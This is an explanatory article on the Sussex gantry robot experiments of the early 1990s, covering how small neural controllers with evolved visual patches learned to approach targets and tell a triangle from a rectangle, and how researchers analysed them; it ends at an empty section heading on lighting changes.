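# Minimal visual cues in evolved robot controllers: the Sussex gantry experiments

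## What was the Sussex gantry robot, and how were its controllers evolved?

The Sussex gantry robot was an experimental machine at the University of Sussex in Brighton, England. In the early 1990s, three researchers there, Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff, used it to evolve small neural networks that steered a robot by sight. Each network was a set of simple simulated units that passed signals to one another. It served as the robot's controller, turning sensor signals into motor commands. A program generated variants, tried each one on the machine, scored its behaviour and bred the next batch from the better scorers, so nobody wrote the controllers by hand. The field that uses this method is called evolutionary robotics.

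Harvey, Husbands and Cliff reported the first results from the gantry in *Seeing the Light* (1994), and believed that nobody had evolved visually guided behaviour in the real world before. A team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne was evolving controllers that made a miniature wheeled robot avoid obstacles. *Evolution of Embodied Intelligence*, by Floreano, Mondada and colleagues at Lausanne, dates both groups' first successes to the spring of 1994. The last Sussex experiment that year produced a controller that approached a white triangle and ignored a white rectangle, using only two small patches of the camera image. It descended from controllers evolved for two easier tasks.

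### Why evolve a controller?

The Sussex researchers turned to evolution because they expected hand design to reach its limit early. Robot builders had traditionally worked on perception, planning and action separately. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, judged the resulting systems fragile and said they needed a great deal of computation. In a newer approach, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT wired one simple behaviour all the way from sensors to motors, debugged it, then added the next as another layer. But layers affect one another, both inside the robot and through the world it moves in, and the designer has to foresee those effects. Ten modules make 45 possible pairs, and the Sussex group expected the design work to grow much faster than the number of modules.

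To evolve controllers, an experimenter needs only a formula for scoring them, called the fitness function. Controllers with higher scores leave more offspring. The formula need not specify how the robot should succeed. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) thought it significant that simulated robots evolved to steer by vision even though the formula didn't refer to visual input. The drawback is that the experimenter gets a good controller without an explanation of how it works.

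This was a forecast about complicated robots, and the early tasks hardly tested it. In *Evolving Visually Guided Robots*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) themselves suggested a usable hand-designed rule for a robot with two light sensors in an empty round room, which was to turn towards the brighter side whenever the difference between the sensor readings was large enough. The experiments could show that evolution produces working visual controllers, but not that people would have failed to design them.

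Brooks had also proposed evolving robot controllers as programs in a high-level language, but the Sussex group preferred networks of simple units. They argued that the ready-made pieces of a high-level language build in the designer's assumptions, and that a small mutation in such a program is more likely to ruin the robot's behaviour. A network also has natural places to add random noise, which they thought reduced the effect of each mutation and so made gradual improvement easier.

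The researchers wanted vision because touch sensors and the sonar of the time were reliable only at close range, which left many robots following walls. A robot that sees can respond to things across the room, and it doesn't need to see well. Many insects get by on low-resolution eyes, and the researchers began with far fewer light readings than the quarter of a million pixels common in computer vision.

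### From simulated vision to a real camera

The first sighted robots were simulated. Cliff and colleagues modelled a round robot with two light receptors in a cylindrical room with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, and evolved controllers that drove it to the centre and kept it there. They calculated the receptors' readings by ray tracing, a graphics technique that follows lines of sight into a scene. Evolving a population of 60 controllers for 100 generations took about a day on a workstation.

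That was acceptable for an empty room, but the computing time for ray tracing rose roughly in proportion to the number of objects. Accuracy was a concern even when computing time was not. A camera captures a cluttered room as fast as a bare one. Harvey and colleagues estimated that a test on the gantry took less than ten times as long as one in the early simulations, and that a richer scene added no further time.

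Evolving controllers on real hardware required a machine that could test hundreds of them unattended and return the robot to its start after each trial. The machine also had to report the robot's position to the scoring program, but not to the controller. The experimenters wanted the arrangement of the robot's visual inputs to evolve as well, which ruled out a fixed set of light sensors. A fleet of mobile robots with radio links and recharging stations might have met these needs, but the gantry was cheaper.

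### The apparatus

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), a later account from Sussex, describes the arena as a black rectangle of 150 by 100 cm with walls 22.5 cm high. A girder moved along rails on either side of the arena, and a platform moved along the girder. The robot, a cylinder about 15 cm across, hung from the platform. Stepper motors, which turn in small exact increments, could move it in any horizontal direction at up to about 20 cm a second.

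The robot had a small monochrome camera that pointed straight down at a mirror angled at 45 degrees, which gave it a view outwards along the arena floor. A motor changed the robot's heading by turning the mirror in steps of 3.75 degrees, giving 96 headings. The camera did not rotate, so its cables never twisted. Underneath, a plastic disc on a joystick detected collisions.

The controller had no direct command of girder or mirror. It issued speeds for a left and a right wheel that did not exist, each a whole number from −2 to 2, with negative values for reverse. If A and B are the two wheel speeds and φ is the robot's heading, the machine converted them as follows:

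- speed along one side of the arena: (A + B) sin φ
- speed along the other side: (A + B) cos φ
- rate of turn: (A − B) divided by the robot's effective diameter

Equal speeds moved the robot straight ahead, and opposite speeds turned it on the spot. Jakobi describes the gantry as a hardware simulation of a small wheeled robot. The simulation was imperfect because the heavy gantry took about two seconds to reach full speed, while the light mirror turned at once. As a result, many of the first random controllers spun jerkily on the spot. In principle, a controller from the gantry could have run a real two-wheeled robot with suitable light sensors. The 1994 experiments did not try this, and Harvey and colleagues thought the differences in physics would probably cause problems.

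The system used three computers. The "Brain PC", a 66 MHz machine, ran the neural network during a trial and the breeding program between generations. The "Vision PC" only turned the camera's picture into input values. A single-board computer drove the motors, read the touch sensor and tracked the robot's position. The computers exchanged brief messages when a value such as a brightness level or wheel speed changed, and the system could run unattended for long periods.

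### What the genes specified

The camera's picture was 64 by 64 pixels, refreshed 50 times a second, but the controller received only one brightness value from each of three circular patches, its receptive fields. The controller's genes set each patch's diameter, its distance from the centre of view and its angle. A patch could be up to about 16 degrees across in a view about 60 degrees wide, with its centre up to about 22 degrees off the camera's axis. The Vision PC averaged 25 pixels scattered across each patch and passed on the result as a value from 0 for dark to 15 for bright.

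The controller received three brightness values instead of 4,096 pixels, and no edges, corners or outlines. The robot could tell shapes apart only by these values and how they changed as it moved. The number, position and size of the patches make up the robot's visual morphology. In 1994, evolution could change the patches' position and size but not their number, although a network could leave a patch unused.

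The brightness values were also unreliable. Individual pixels drifted by up to 2 units on the 16-level scale even when the robot stood still. The dark walls were unevenly lit, and two thin bolts that held up the lower part of the robot appeared as dark bars whenever the mirror faced them. A controller could in principle orient itself by a bright stretch of wall or a bolt instead of the target.

The network had its own string of genes, which could vary in length. Every network had seven input units, three for the patches and four for touch, and four output units, two for each wheel. The signal to a wheel was the difference between its two output units, so the wheel could run backwards. The genes could add any number of hidden units between the inputs and outputs, and could connect any unit to any other, including in loops. All connections had the same strength and time delay, and nothing in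 the network changed during a robot's life. A mutation to this string could alter only the wiring or the number of hidden units.

Each unit had two separate channels, one to excite other units and one to silence them. Harvey and colleagues gave the excitatory channel this output function, where x is the sum of a unit's excitatory inputs plus a little random noise:

- F(x) = 0 if x ≤ T₁
- F(x) = (x − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) if T₁ < x < T₂
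- F(x) = 1 if x ≥ T₂

They set T₁ to 0 and T₂ to 2, so the output between those limits was x/2. The noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. In the second channel, a unit sent a 1 along its inhibitory connections if its excitatory inputs summed to more than a threshold Tᵥ of 0.75, and a 0 otherwise. A 1 cut the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero, however strongly other units were exciting it. This veto gives the veto network its name. Cliff and colleagues offered it as a crude model of inhibition in invertebrate nervous systems, with a visual neuron of the locust as their example.

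For example, a unit with two excitatory inputs of 0.5 each has a total input of 1.0, so its excitatory output is about 0.5, plus or minus noise. Since 1.0 is above 0.75, the unit also silences every unit its inhibitory connections lead to. In the version of the network Cliff and colleagues described, a silenced unit could still silence others.

### How the breeding worked

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, evolved the controllers in a population of 30. It ranked them by score after testing and chose parents so that the best controller was twice as likely to breed as the one ranked in the middle. Offspring combined genes from two parents, with random mutations at a rate of 1 bit for the visual genes and 1.8 bits for the network genes. The best controller also passed unchanged into the next generation. Each generation took about an hour and a half, or three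 minutes per controller.

Every controller had four trials of about 25 seconds, and its fitness was the worst of the four scores. Earlier work by Harvey and colleagues supported this choice. In 1992 they had evolved simulated robots, equipped only with touch sensors, to travel around as large an area as possible. Scoring each robot by its average over several runs produced better average performance but very poor worst runs. Scoring by the worst run brought average and worst performance much closer together. On the gantry, this rule also favoured controllers that used their sensors. The four trials began in the same corner with the robot facing four different ways, so a controller that repeated one fixed movement would go the wrong way in most of them.

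The first two attempts started from random populations, as was normal, and failed, with little progress after 15 generations. Harvey and colleagues attributed this to mating between unrelated controllers. Crossing two networks that each do something promising in a different way nearly always produces useless offspring. Combining genes begins to help only when the members of the population are already close relatives, so one lucky individual's descendants must first take over a random population, which uses up the early generations.

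The researchers made the first selection themselves. They watched 30 random controllers and looked for behaviour that seemed interesting. Two moved forwards, and moved differently when the white target came into view. The researchers picked one of the two and filled the next generation with copies of it, relying on mutation for variety. They could not have used the fitness function to choose, because noise obscured the differences between scores at that stage.

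This shortcut affects how much credit the fitness function deserves. The ancestor could not find and approach a target, but it already reacted to one, and the researchers chose it partly for that reason. Harvey and colleagues were open about this and regarded human direction as part of the method.

### The big target and the small target

For the first task the researchers covered one long wall with white paper, 150 cm wide and 22 cm high. The fitness function was

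E₁ = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₂₀

where each Y is the robot's distance from the opposite wall at one of 20 evenly spaced moments in a trial. A robot scored well if it reached the white wall early and stayed there. One that had not moved at all in the first third of a trial scored zero.

Two runs from the cloned population each produced very fit controllers in fewer than 10 generations. The best controllers made the robot turn on the spot until the target came into view, drive straight at it and stop on arrival. They also avoided the other walls by vision alone, which the researchers had not planned. A software error, discovered later, had switched off all the touch sensors and made the task much harder than intended.

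For the second task they replaced the white wall with a strip of paper 22 cm wide, about two thirds of the way along the same wall and away from the starting corner. The new formula was

E₂ = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀)

where each d is the distance from the robot to the centre of the target. The ideal score is zero, and every centimetre of distance counts against the robot. Evolution did not start afresh. The researchers took the twelfth generation of a big-target run as the new starting population. Its champion at the old task did very poorly at the new one, and a different member of the population did best. Within six more generations a controller had evolved that found the small target from all four starting directions.

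This controller could do more than the fitness function had required. It coped when Harvey and colleagues started it from random positions and headings, moved the target, and tried smaller targets and other shapes. It even followed a white cylinder that they pushed around the arena. Other controllers from these experiments were much less dependable. When started from new positions or faced with the moving cylinder, they tended to chase spots of light reflected on the walls. They relied on features of the arena that happened to go with success in the four standard trials.

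To see whether the big target had helped, the researchers ran the small-target task on its own, from the same cloned ancestor. Good scorers appeared after 15 generations. The staged route had taken 18, 12 on the big target and six on the small, so it saved no time. But the controllers from the direct run generalised much less well to varied conditions than the best one from the staged run. This comparison rests on one run of each kind, and evolutionary runs differ a good deal by chance. Harvey and colleagues called the result suggestive and said they had too little data for any statistically significant claim. They gave the same warning about their success with cloned populations, which rested on a handful of runs.

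They then started the triangle task with the last generation of the staged small-target run. These controllers could already find a white object on a dark wall and drive up to it, and the wall now had two such objects.

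## How did the 1994 controller tell the triangle from the rectangle?

Harvey and colleagues put two white paper shapes on the wall, a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, about the size of an A4 sheet, and an isosceles triangle with the same base width and height. The robot therefore couldn't pick out the triangle by its height or by its width at the bottom. Later accounts put the arena's walls at 22.5 cm, in which case the paper would have stuck up above them.

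The controller could have used the total amount of white to tell the shapes apart, because the triangle covers half as much wall as the rectangle. Kato and Floreano, in *An Evolutionary Active-Vision System*, ruled out this cue when they later evolved a program at Lausanne to tell triangles from squares in still images. They drew each triangle twice as wide as it was high, which gave it the same area as a square of equal height. The Sussex researchers did not match the areas, but their best controller relied on the brightness at two places near an edge of the paper, not the total.

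Trials began near the opposite wall, from four starts that together favoured neither target. The robot directly faced the rectangle in one and the triangle in another. In the remaining two it was midway between the targets, once facing the wall and once facing away from it.

### The fitness function

The new formula rewarded nearness to the triangle and penalised nearness to the rectangle. At each of 20 moments in a trial, the scoring program worked out a reward R and a penalty P, and the score was

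E₃ = (R₁ − P₁) + (R₂ − P₂) + … + (R₂₀ − P₂₀)

The reward depends on two distances. D is the distance from the triangle to the gantry's origin, the point to which the machine returned the robot after each trial. The other distance, d, is how far the robot is from the triangle at that moment. D − d is therefore zero for a robot sitting at the origin and grows as the robot closes in. The two terms work as follows:

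- R = D − d while the robot is further from the triangle than a set threshold
- R = 3 × (D − d) once it is nearer than the threshold
- P = 0 while the robot is further from the rectangle than the same threshold
- once it is nearer, P is a penalty calculated from the robot's position and the distance between the two targets

To illustrate the effect of the tripling with invented numbers, suppose the triangle is 100 cm from the origin and the threshold is 25 cm. At any moment, a robot 60 cm from the triangle scores 40 points, and one 26 cm away scores 74. At 24 cm, the robot scores 3 × 76, or 228. A controller that gets the robot into this zone early and keeps it there far outscores one that only drifts towards the right end of the wall.

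The targets stood more than twice the threshold distance apart, so the bonus zone and the penalty zone didn't overlap. In the gap between the zones, the rectangle had no effect on the score. The evolved controller set off towards the rectangle but broke off before reaching the penalty zone, so it lost only time.

The formula again scored only the robot's position. Shape mattered only because the robot had no other dependable way to tell the targets apart. On the earlier tasks, only a controller's worst trial had counted. If the researchers kept that rule, a controller that drove to the first white object it found would have scored badly, because one of the four starts pointed it straight at the rectangle.

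The starting population came from the small-target run. In their survey *Evolutionary Robotics*, Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (1998) describe this practice of carrying one population through harder and harder tasks as a difference between Sussex and other groups. After about 15 generations on the new task, fit controllers appeared that approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starts. The researchers also started the best one from many other positions and headings near the far wall, and it behaved in much the same way. They described these extra trials in words and gave no success rate.

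### Two patches and ten units

With the best small-target controller, the robot turned until the target fell within receptive field 1, then drove straight for as long as that field stayed bright, whatever the brightness in field 2. If it lost the target, it turned again. Such a controller would approach a white rectangle as readily as a white triangle, so the starting population's behaviour had to change.

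The triangle controller used fields 1 and 2 together. Harvey and colleagues stressed this because their earlier controllers had used only one patch at a time. Field 3 was encoded in the genes but played no part in the behaviour. The robot moved forward only when field 2 was bright and field 1 was dark. This nearly reversed the role of field 1, since brightness there had sent the best small-target controller straight ahead and now made the robot turn.

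Ten units and their connections formed the part of the network that affected behaviour. The veto patch fed unit 0 and the drive patch fed unit 1. Units 12 and 13 drove the left wheel forwards and backwards, and unit 14 drove the right wheel forwards. The output for reversing the right wheel did not affect behaviour. The remaining units passed signals between these input and output units or kept the robot turning when nothing bright was in view.

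The table gives the robot's behaviour for each combination of signals that Harvey and colleagues described.

| Veto patch (field 1) | Drive patch (field 2) | In the network | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | a loop of units 3, 5, 6 and 11 is active | turns on the spot |
| high | low | unit 0 excites unit 14 | turns |
| medium high | medium high | units 12 and 13 roughly cancel out; unit 14 is strongly active | turns |
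| high | high | unit 0 silences unit 4, unit 13 silences itself; only unit 14 remains active | turns |
| low | high | units 12 and 14 are active; unit 13 is silent | drives straight ahead |

The robot turns by default and drives off only when one combination of light and dark falls on the two patches. Turning sweeps its view along the walls, so the robot can search without a separate search routine.

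When both patches are dark, something other than light must drive the wheels. In the small-target controller, a similar turning circuit was driven by noise. The software error that disabled the touch sensors had left one touch input fluctuating between 0 and 0.25, and the controller had evolved to use this fluctuation. Every unit in the veto network also added a little noise, so a loop of units could become active without any light.

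A unit sends out inhibition only when its excitatory input exceeds 0.75, and this veto threshold separates medium brightness from high. To use invented values, a patch across the edge of a target might have 15 of its 25 sampled pixels on white paper at a brightness of 15 and ten on dark wall at a brightness of 2. The average is 9.8 out of 15, or about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too low to trigger a veto. If both patches are like this, the left wheel's forward and reverse outputs roughly cancel while the right wheel runs forwards, so the robot turns.

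When the drive patch is fully bright, the reverse output for the left wheel switches off, so both wheels run forwards and the robot drives straight. Unit 4 relays part of this forward drive. If the veto patch is also bright, unit 0 switches off unit 4, the robot stops driving straight, and the right wheel again runs alone.

By this rule the controller should also turn away from a large, evenly white surface, because both patches would be bright. Its ancestors had evolved to drive up to such a surface, the white wall of the first task.

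### One approach to each target

Suppose the robot starts by turning on the spot and the rectangle comes into view. At some heading, the drive patch falls on the white paper while the veto patch is still on the dark wall beyond the edge. Only this combination produces forward motion, so the robot at first moves towards the rectangle. Harvey and colleagues reported that it often fixed on the rectangle's edge in this way.

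As the robot approaches, the rectangle takes up more of the camera's view, and its edge moves outwards over the veto patch. Now both patches are bright, and the robot turns away from the rectangle and round to the triangle.

The approach to the triangle starts the same way, with the drive patch bright and the veto patch dark. The triangle also grows in the picture until it covers the veto patch, and the robot turns. But with the triangle, a slight turn is enough to move the veto patch off the white paper while the drive patch stays on it. The robot then drives forward again, usually with only a small change from its original path. If the growing triangle covers the veto patch again, the robot can make the same correction.

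The robot's behaviour on arrival depended on the angle at which it reached the paper. Sometimes it stopped, and at other times it slowly rotated away from the triangle and then looped back towards it. It didn't need a separate signal to stop, because the gantry's software blocked all movement into or along a wall during contact, so a robot with both wheels running forwards would have stayed where it was. Both behaviours could score well because they kept the robot near the triangle.

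### Why the sloping edge makes a difference

The controller treats the two targets alike until both patches are bright. After that, its response depends on which patch leaves the white paper first as the robot turns. If the veto patch leaves first, the robot drives on. If the drive patch leaves first, the robot keeps turning until both patches are dark and the target is out of view.

The rectangle's sides are vertical, so the height of a patch doesn't affect when it crosses the edge. Each side of the triangle slopes inwards by 10.5 cm over a height of 29.5 cm, or about 0.36 cm per centimetre of height, so a patch that falls higher on the triangle has less white paper to cross and reaches the edge sooner.

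An invented layout shows how this could produce the reported behaviour. In this example, the robot always turns left, so its patches sweep leftwards along the wall. At some distance from the wall, the drive patch falls 5 cm above the bottom of the targets, and the veto patch falls 15 cm above the drive patch and 2 cm to its right. For simplicity, the example treats each patch as a point.

The patches sweep in from the right, and the drive patch reaches the rectangle first because it is 2 cm ahead. The robot drives forwards until the rectangle looks large enough to cover both patches, then turns left again. The patches now cross the white paper to its left-hand edge, where the drive patch, still ahead, leaves first. The veto patch is then bright and the drive patch dark, so the robot keeps turning, and nothing on this side of the rectangle makes it drive forwards again.

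On the triangle, the white paper is 17.4 cm wide at the height of the drive patch. At the height of the veto patch, which is higher, the paper is 6.8 cm wide and its left-hand edge is 5.3 cm further to the right. The veto patch trails the drive patch by only 2 cm, so the veto patch leaves the paper first, when the drive patch still has about 3.3 cm of white to cross. During that stretch, the robot has the combination it needs to drive forwards.

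The slope of an edge is useful to a moving robot because it hardly changes as the robot drives straight at the target, even though the image of the triangle gets larger. A rule based on the target's apparent width would have had to allow for distance.

The real arrangement was coarser than this example. The patches were discs, not points, and their brightness changed gradually as they crossed an edge. The mirror turned in steps of 3.75 degrees. Harvey and colleagues noted that either the patches or the important features of the scene had to be somewhat wider than one step, or the robot could skip over a feature. Broad patches would have made the mechanism less precise but less likely to miss an edge.

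The patches matched the triangle because their positions evolved together with the network's wiring. Moving the veto patch or changing the wiring could each, on its own, spoil or improve the behaviour. Telling the shapes apart depended largely on where the patches were, so the network only had to respond when the drive patch was bright and the veto patch was dark.

### Brightness at one moment, or a sequence?

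In a later summary, Kato and Floreano describe the mechanism a little differently. They place the two patches along a diagonal line and attribute the robot's choice between turning and driving straight to a difference in brightness between them, which agrees with the 1994 account. One sentence of their summary mistakenly has the robot approaching the rectangle, but a later sentence identifies the target correctly. They add that the strategy depended on continuously updating the patches as the camera swept across the scene.

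In another version, the two patches line up with one side of the triangle and brighten one after the other as the robot rotates, and their order determines whether it approaches. Harvey and colleagues instead described a response to the brightness of both patches at the same moment.

The two versions overlap more than they seem to. When a rotating robot's patches cross an edge at different moments, one is briefly bright while the other is dark. If the drive patch is the bright one, the robot goes forwards. The robot therefore usually reaches the combination it needs through a sequence of crossings, but the rule in the table does not depend on their order. Suppose someone covered the camera, pointed the robot so that only the drive patch lay on white paper, and then uncovered the camera. By the 1994 account, the robot should drive forwards even though neither patch had swept across an edge.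 A controller that relied on order alone would have no sequence to respond to.

Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, found both mechanisms among later controllers that evolved to approach the triangle. Some moved until one visual input was high and the other lower. Others had two inputs, one above the other, and depended on the lower one becoming bright well before the upper one, which happens on a triangle but not on a rectangle. As its makers described it, the 1994 controller compared two brightness levels, like the first group.

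### How little vision the task needed

Harvey and colleagues presented the result as evidence that a robot can do such a task with "extremely minimal vision systems and very small networks". Each patch had 16 possible brightness levels, so the two patches together could be in only 256 different states. The controller had no stored picture of a triangle and no units for detecting lines or corners. Its rule did not require an apex or three sides, so the robot would probably also have approached a white shape with a flat top and the same sloping left-hand side.

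In *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, Cliff and Noble call the problem "a simple visual categorisation task", but whether telling two targets apart amounts to perceiving their shapes is a separate question. The 1994 paper described a controller that reached one particular triangle on one wall under steady ceiling lights, and did not claim that the robot recognised triangles in general. The controller could fail under other lighting.

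The researchers also wanted to show the value of evolving the visual morphology along with the network, and concluded that they had. The experiment only partly supports this. It shows that the method can produce a patch layout that suits the targets well and needs very little processing. But they reported no run in which the patches stayed fixed while the wiring evolved, so readers can't tell how much letting the patches move helped. They also described only one run of the triangle task, which proves that two patches can be enough but is little evidence of how often evolution would find this solution.

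## How did the researchers find out what the controllers were using?

The Sussex researchers analysed their evolved controllers with methods from neuroethology, the study of how an animal's nervous system generates its behaviour. They traced the wiring, recorded activity while the robot moved and looked for parts they could leave out. They couldn't simply write down and solve equations for a whole network, because the units' output functions had sharp corners and random noise entered at several points. Meyer and colleagues saw a scientific reason to do this analysis, because evolved controllers may work by mechanisms very different from those cognitive science usually proposes.

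The researchers developed the method on simulated robots before the gantry was ready. Put together from several papers, it had six steps:

1. Draw the full network from the genes, and delete any unit or connection that cannot affect the wheels.
2. Record every sensor, unit and wheel during a run, and delete the units that stay inactive.
3. Run the robot again to check that the deletions have not changed its behaviour.
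4. Find the feedback loops and calculate what each does without outside input.
5. Trace the paths that remain from the visual inputs to the wheels.
6. Combine the network with the placing of its light sensors and the robot's movement, to explain the path it takes.

The deletions removed a lot because evolution has no separate step for removing unused parts. A connection that helped an ancestor can stay in the genes long after it stops being useful.

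### Two robots that behaved alike

Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992), in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, analysed two of the simulated controllers that drove a robot to the centre of the round, black-walled room. They had evolved eight separate populations and chose the best controller from each of the two most successful, naming them C1 and C2. Both robots went to the centre and stayed there. C1 spun on the spot, while C2 drove backwards and ended in tight circles.

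C1's network had 15 units. The researchers removed one that had no outgoing connections, then those that were idle or dealt only with collisions, which left 11. Three of the 11 were touch inputs. The robot avoided the walls by sight and no longer needed its touch sensors, and these three units had become links in the visual circuit.

Noise still made the recordings hard to read, so the researchers switched off the noise inside the network, which biologists cannot do with an animal. The robot performed nearly as well without it, and its path now had three distinct stages: a tight turn, a wider turn in the opposite direction and the final spin.

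One of the former touch inputs, unit 2, controlled the change from approaching to spinning. While it received enough light, unit 2 silenced unit 12 and the robot turned tightly until it faced the dark wall. The light then dropped, and unit 12 came on just long enough to start a turn the other way. As the robot swung away from the wall, the light rose and unit 2 silenced unit 12 again, but by then unit 13 was exciting itself and stayed on. The turn was now wide enough to carry the robot to the centre. There the dark walls filled more of its view, so the light dropped and unit 12 came back on, making the robot spin.

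C2's two light receptors pointed 60 degrees to either side of straight ahead, compared with 6 degrees in C1. The unit that received the left receptor's signal had only inhibitory connections, and in the recordings its input never reached the veto threshold, so it had no effect on the rest of the network. Cliff and colleagues concluded that C2 steered with its right receptor alone.

They simplified C2's circuit further by looking for units that only passed a signal on. Such a unit halves the signal and delays it, so it acts as a slower connection of strength 0.5. Two parallel connections between the same pair of units act as one connection of strength 2. So evolution had produced connections of different strengths, although the genes could specify only one strength.

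In the simplified diagram, C2's behaviour depended on unit 1. When the right receptor received enough light, unit 1 silenced unit 15 and the robot turned tightly. Away from the centre, turning reduced the light, so unit 15 became active again and the robot went straight. The light stayed high enough for the robot to keep turning only near the centre.

### How noise could drive a wheel

Some controllers kept the wheels running when the sensors supplied no signal at all. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, traced this to feedback loops that amplify a unit's own noise. For a unit with connections back to itself, they wrote the output O at time t as

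O(t) = k × (O(t − 1) + n(t))

where n is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and k is 0.5 for each connection from the unit back to itself. The unit's output function keeps O between 0 and 1.

Once O reaches 1, it is sure to stay there only if k × (1 − 0.1) is greater than 1, so k must be above 1.11. Two connections give a k of 1, which is too low, but three give 1.5. With three, a small chance rise grows by half in every cycle, so an output of 0.1 would pass 1 after six cycles even if no more noise were added. Husbands and colleagues calculated a probability above 0.999 that the unit would reach full output within 40 cycles, the minimum number the network ran for each step of the robot. A loop through several units had the same property. The researchers found at least one of these "generator units" in nearly every successful network they studied.

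One example was a robot with only touch sensors, which drove in wide circles until it hit something. A generator unit held the right wheel at full speed and, through a connection that halved its signal, the left wheel at half speed. By about the 70th generation, the population had a better controller, in which noise made the same unit's output vary between 0.55 and 0.79 instead of staying at maximum. The right wheel changed from half to full speed at 0.67, so the robot kept switching between a curve and a straight line and followed a wider path, which scored higher. The researchers had expected noise to add useful dynamics, but a human designer would probably not have thought of using it this way.

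### A mistaken conclusion about C2

The researchers concluded from their analysis of the circuits that C1 and C2 both recognised the centre by a particular level of brightness. That level depended on the height of the walls relative to the width of the room, so both controllers should have been tied to the proportions of the room they evolved in. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) reported in *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution* that this prediction was wrong for C2.

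The researchers discovered the mistake while trying to evolve better controllers. They had evolved eight new populations in rooms with a radius of 20 units and walls that varied from 5 to 40 units in height. For comparison, they tested C1 and C2 over the same range of heights, though both had evolved only with walls 15 units high. C1 rapidly got worse as the walls dropped below 15 units. C2 performed about equally well at all heights, and better than the controllers that had evolved with varying walls.

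To explain this, Cliff and colleagues had to include the room in their analysis. They described each light receptor's position by its distance from the room's centre and the angle between its line of sight and the line to the centre. For a given wall height, these two numbers determine the brightness the receptor receives. The researchers divided the possible positions into regions according to the readings of the two receptors. They then used the network's feedback loops to calculate which way the robot would most probably move in each region, and drew the results as a field of arrows.

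The robot's paths agreed closely with the arrows. At every wall height, the arrows led to at least one state in which the robot settled into nearly ideal behaviour, circling the centre at a constant distance and angle to it. This agreement is better evidence than the stage-by-stage account of C1, because the arrows came from theory and the robot could have failed to follow them, while the researchers fitted the account of C1 to runs they had already recorded.

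The tracing of C2's connections was correct, but the conclusion about how the circuit would behave in other rooms was wrong. Deletions have a similar weakness. The researchers had dismissed C2's left receptor based on runs with walls 15 units high, but their later calculation included both receptors. Lower walls leave more white floor and ceiling in view, so the unit they had thought idle may have reached its threshold in those rooms.

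### The controller that followed a moving target

Harvey and colleagues wanted to know how their best small-target controller could follow a white cylinder on the gantry, although it had evolved only to approach a fixed strip of paper. Their analysis reduced the controller to twelve active units and two of its three receptive fields. The table gives the robot's behaviour for each combination of signals.

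| Field 1 | Field 2 | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | turns on the spot, unsteadily |
| low | medium high | drives round in a circle of medium radius |
| low | very high | turns on the spot, because unit 1 silences itself |
| high | any level | drives straight ahead |

While field 1 was bright, inhibition between the motor signals kept the robot on its line. When field 1 was dark, field 2 affected how the robot turned.

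Harvey and colleagues thought the medium circle was especially important for following the cylinder smoothly. They did not explain why, but the table suggests that it helps the robot keep up with a moving target. When the target slips out of field 1 and partly into field 2, the robot keeps travelling in a curve instead of stopping to spin. A robot could have managed the original task by turning and driving straight, so the four standard trials gave little hint of how the circling was useful.

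The analysis also showed that this controller did not rely only on the target. In the standard small-target trials, the position of field 2 let it use other visual features of the arena to fix on the paper quickly. The researchers did not identify these features. The controller evidently did not need them, since it still found the target after the researchers changed its starting position and moved the paper.

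### A fault that became part of the controller

When both receptive fields were dark, the robot's search depended on unit 5, the touch input that the software error had left fluctuating between 0 and 0.25. Its random values fed two linked feedback loops that turned the robot on the spot.

Unit 5 was much noisier than the rest of the network. An ordinary unit with no input adds noise of at most 0.1 and halves it, so its output never exceeds 0.05. Unit 5 could output five times as much. These random values were present in every trial, and controllers that used them well scored well, regardless of whether the signal was intended or came from a fault. The triangle controller, which descended from the same line, also had unit 5 in its turning loop.

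An observer would have seen a robot that turned until it found the target, roughly as an engineer would have designed it to do. Tests with new starting positions, other shapes or a moving target would not have exposed the dependence on unit 5, because the same faulty software ran in all of them. Repairing the software might have exposed it by removing the signal that started the turn. Harvey and colleagues did not report trying this, so it is unclear whether the ordinary noise in the other units would have kept the robot turning.

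### Chasing spots of light

The small-target controllers that chased reflected light had a weakness that observers could see without examining the controllers' internal workings. Harvey and colleagues did not say how many such controllers there were.

In the standard trials the starting corner and the paper target never changed, so a patch of reflected light could serve as a landmark. A robot that first headed for the patch might then have been well placed to find the target. When the researchers changed the start or moved the target, the patch was no longer a reliable guide, and they could see without a circuit diagram that the robot was going after the wrong thing.

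A circuit diagram might not have revealed that a controller would chase reflections. The best tracker drove straight ahead whenever field 1 was bright, a rule that does not distinguish white paper from a bright enough reflection. Whether a controller with such a rule finds the target or chases reflections depends on where its receptive fields point, how large they are and what else in the room is bright. To predict this from the diagram, the researchers would have had to suspect that reflections mattered and include them in their analysis. The wider test did not require that suspicion, but it could not show which receptive field or connections were responsible.

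Harvey and colleagues concluded that experimenters must set up the task and surroundings very carefully if they want robust behaviour. High scores in the standard trials had not predicted which controllers would cope with new conditions.

### Why the analysis was feasible, and how much of it they published

The networks were small enough for a person to follow, with about a dozen active units and two visual inputs that mattered. Each network ran as a program, so the researchers could read the value of any unit at any moment. Cliff and colleagues had chosen a bare round room for the simulated robots partly because it made the analysis easier. The gantry was harder to analyze because its camera and lighting introduced noise that nobody could remove.

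The published account of the gantry controllers is short. Harvey and colleagues said they could give "only a brief description" of the tracker, and they twice wrote "it can be shown" without showing how. They referred readers to *Circle in the round*, a journal article by Husbands, Harvey and Cliff about the earlier sighted robots, for the details of the method.

The paper gives even less space to the triangle controller, with a diagram of its active units and receptive fields, a plot of four runs and one paragraph on how it worked. It doesn't report any recordings of unit activity, runs with a unit deleted, or a predicted path to compare with a real one. The description fits the diagram, and the same researchers had successfully predicted a robot's movements from its network for C2. But they didn't publish that kind of check for the triangle controller, which became their best-known example.

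## What happened when the lighting changed?

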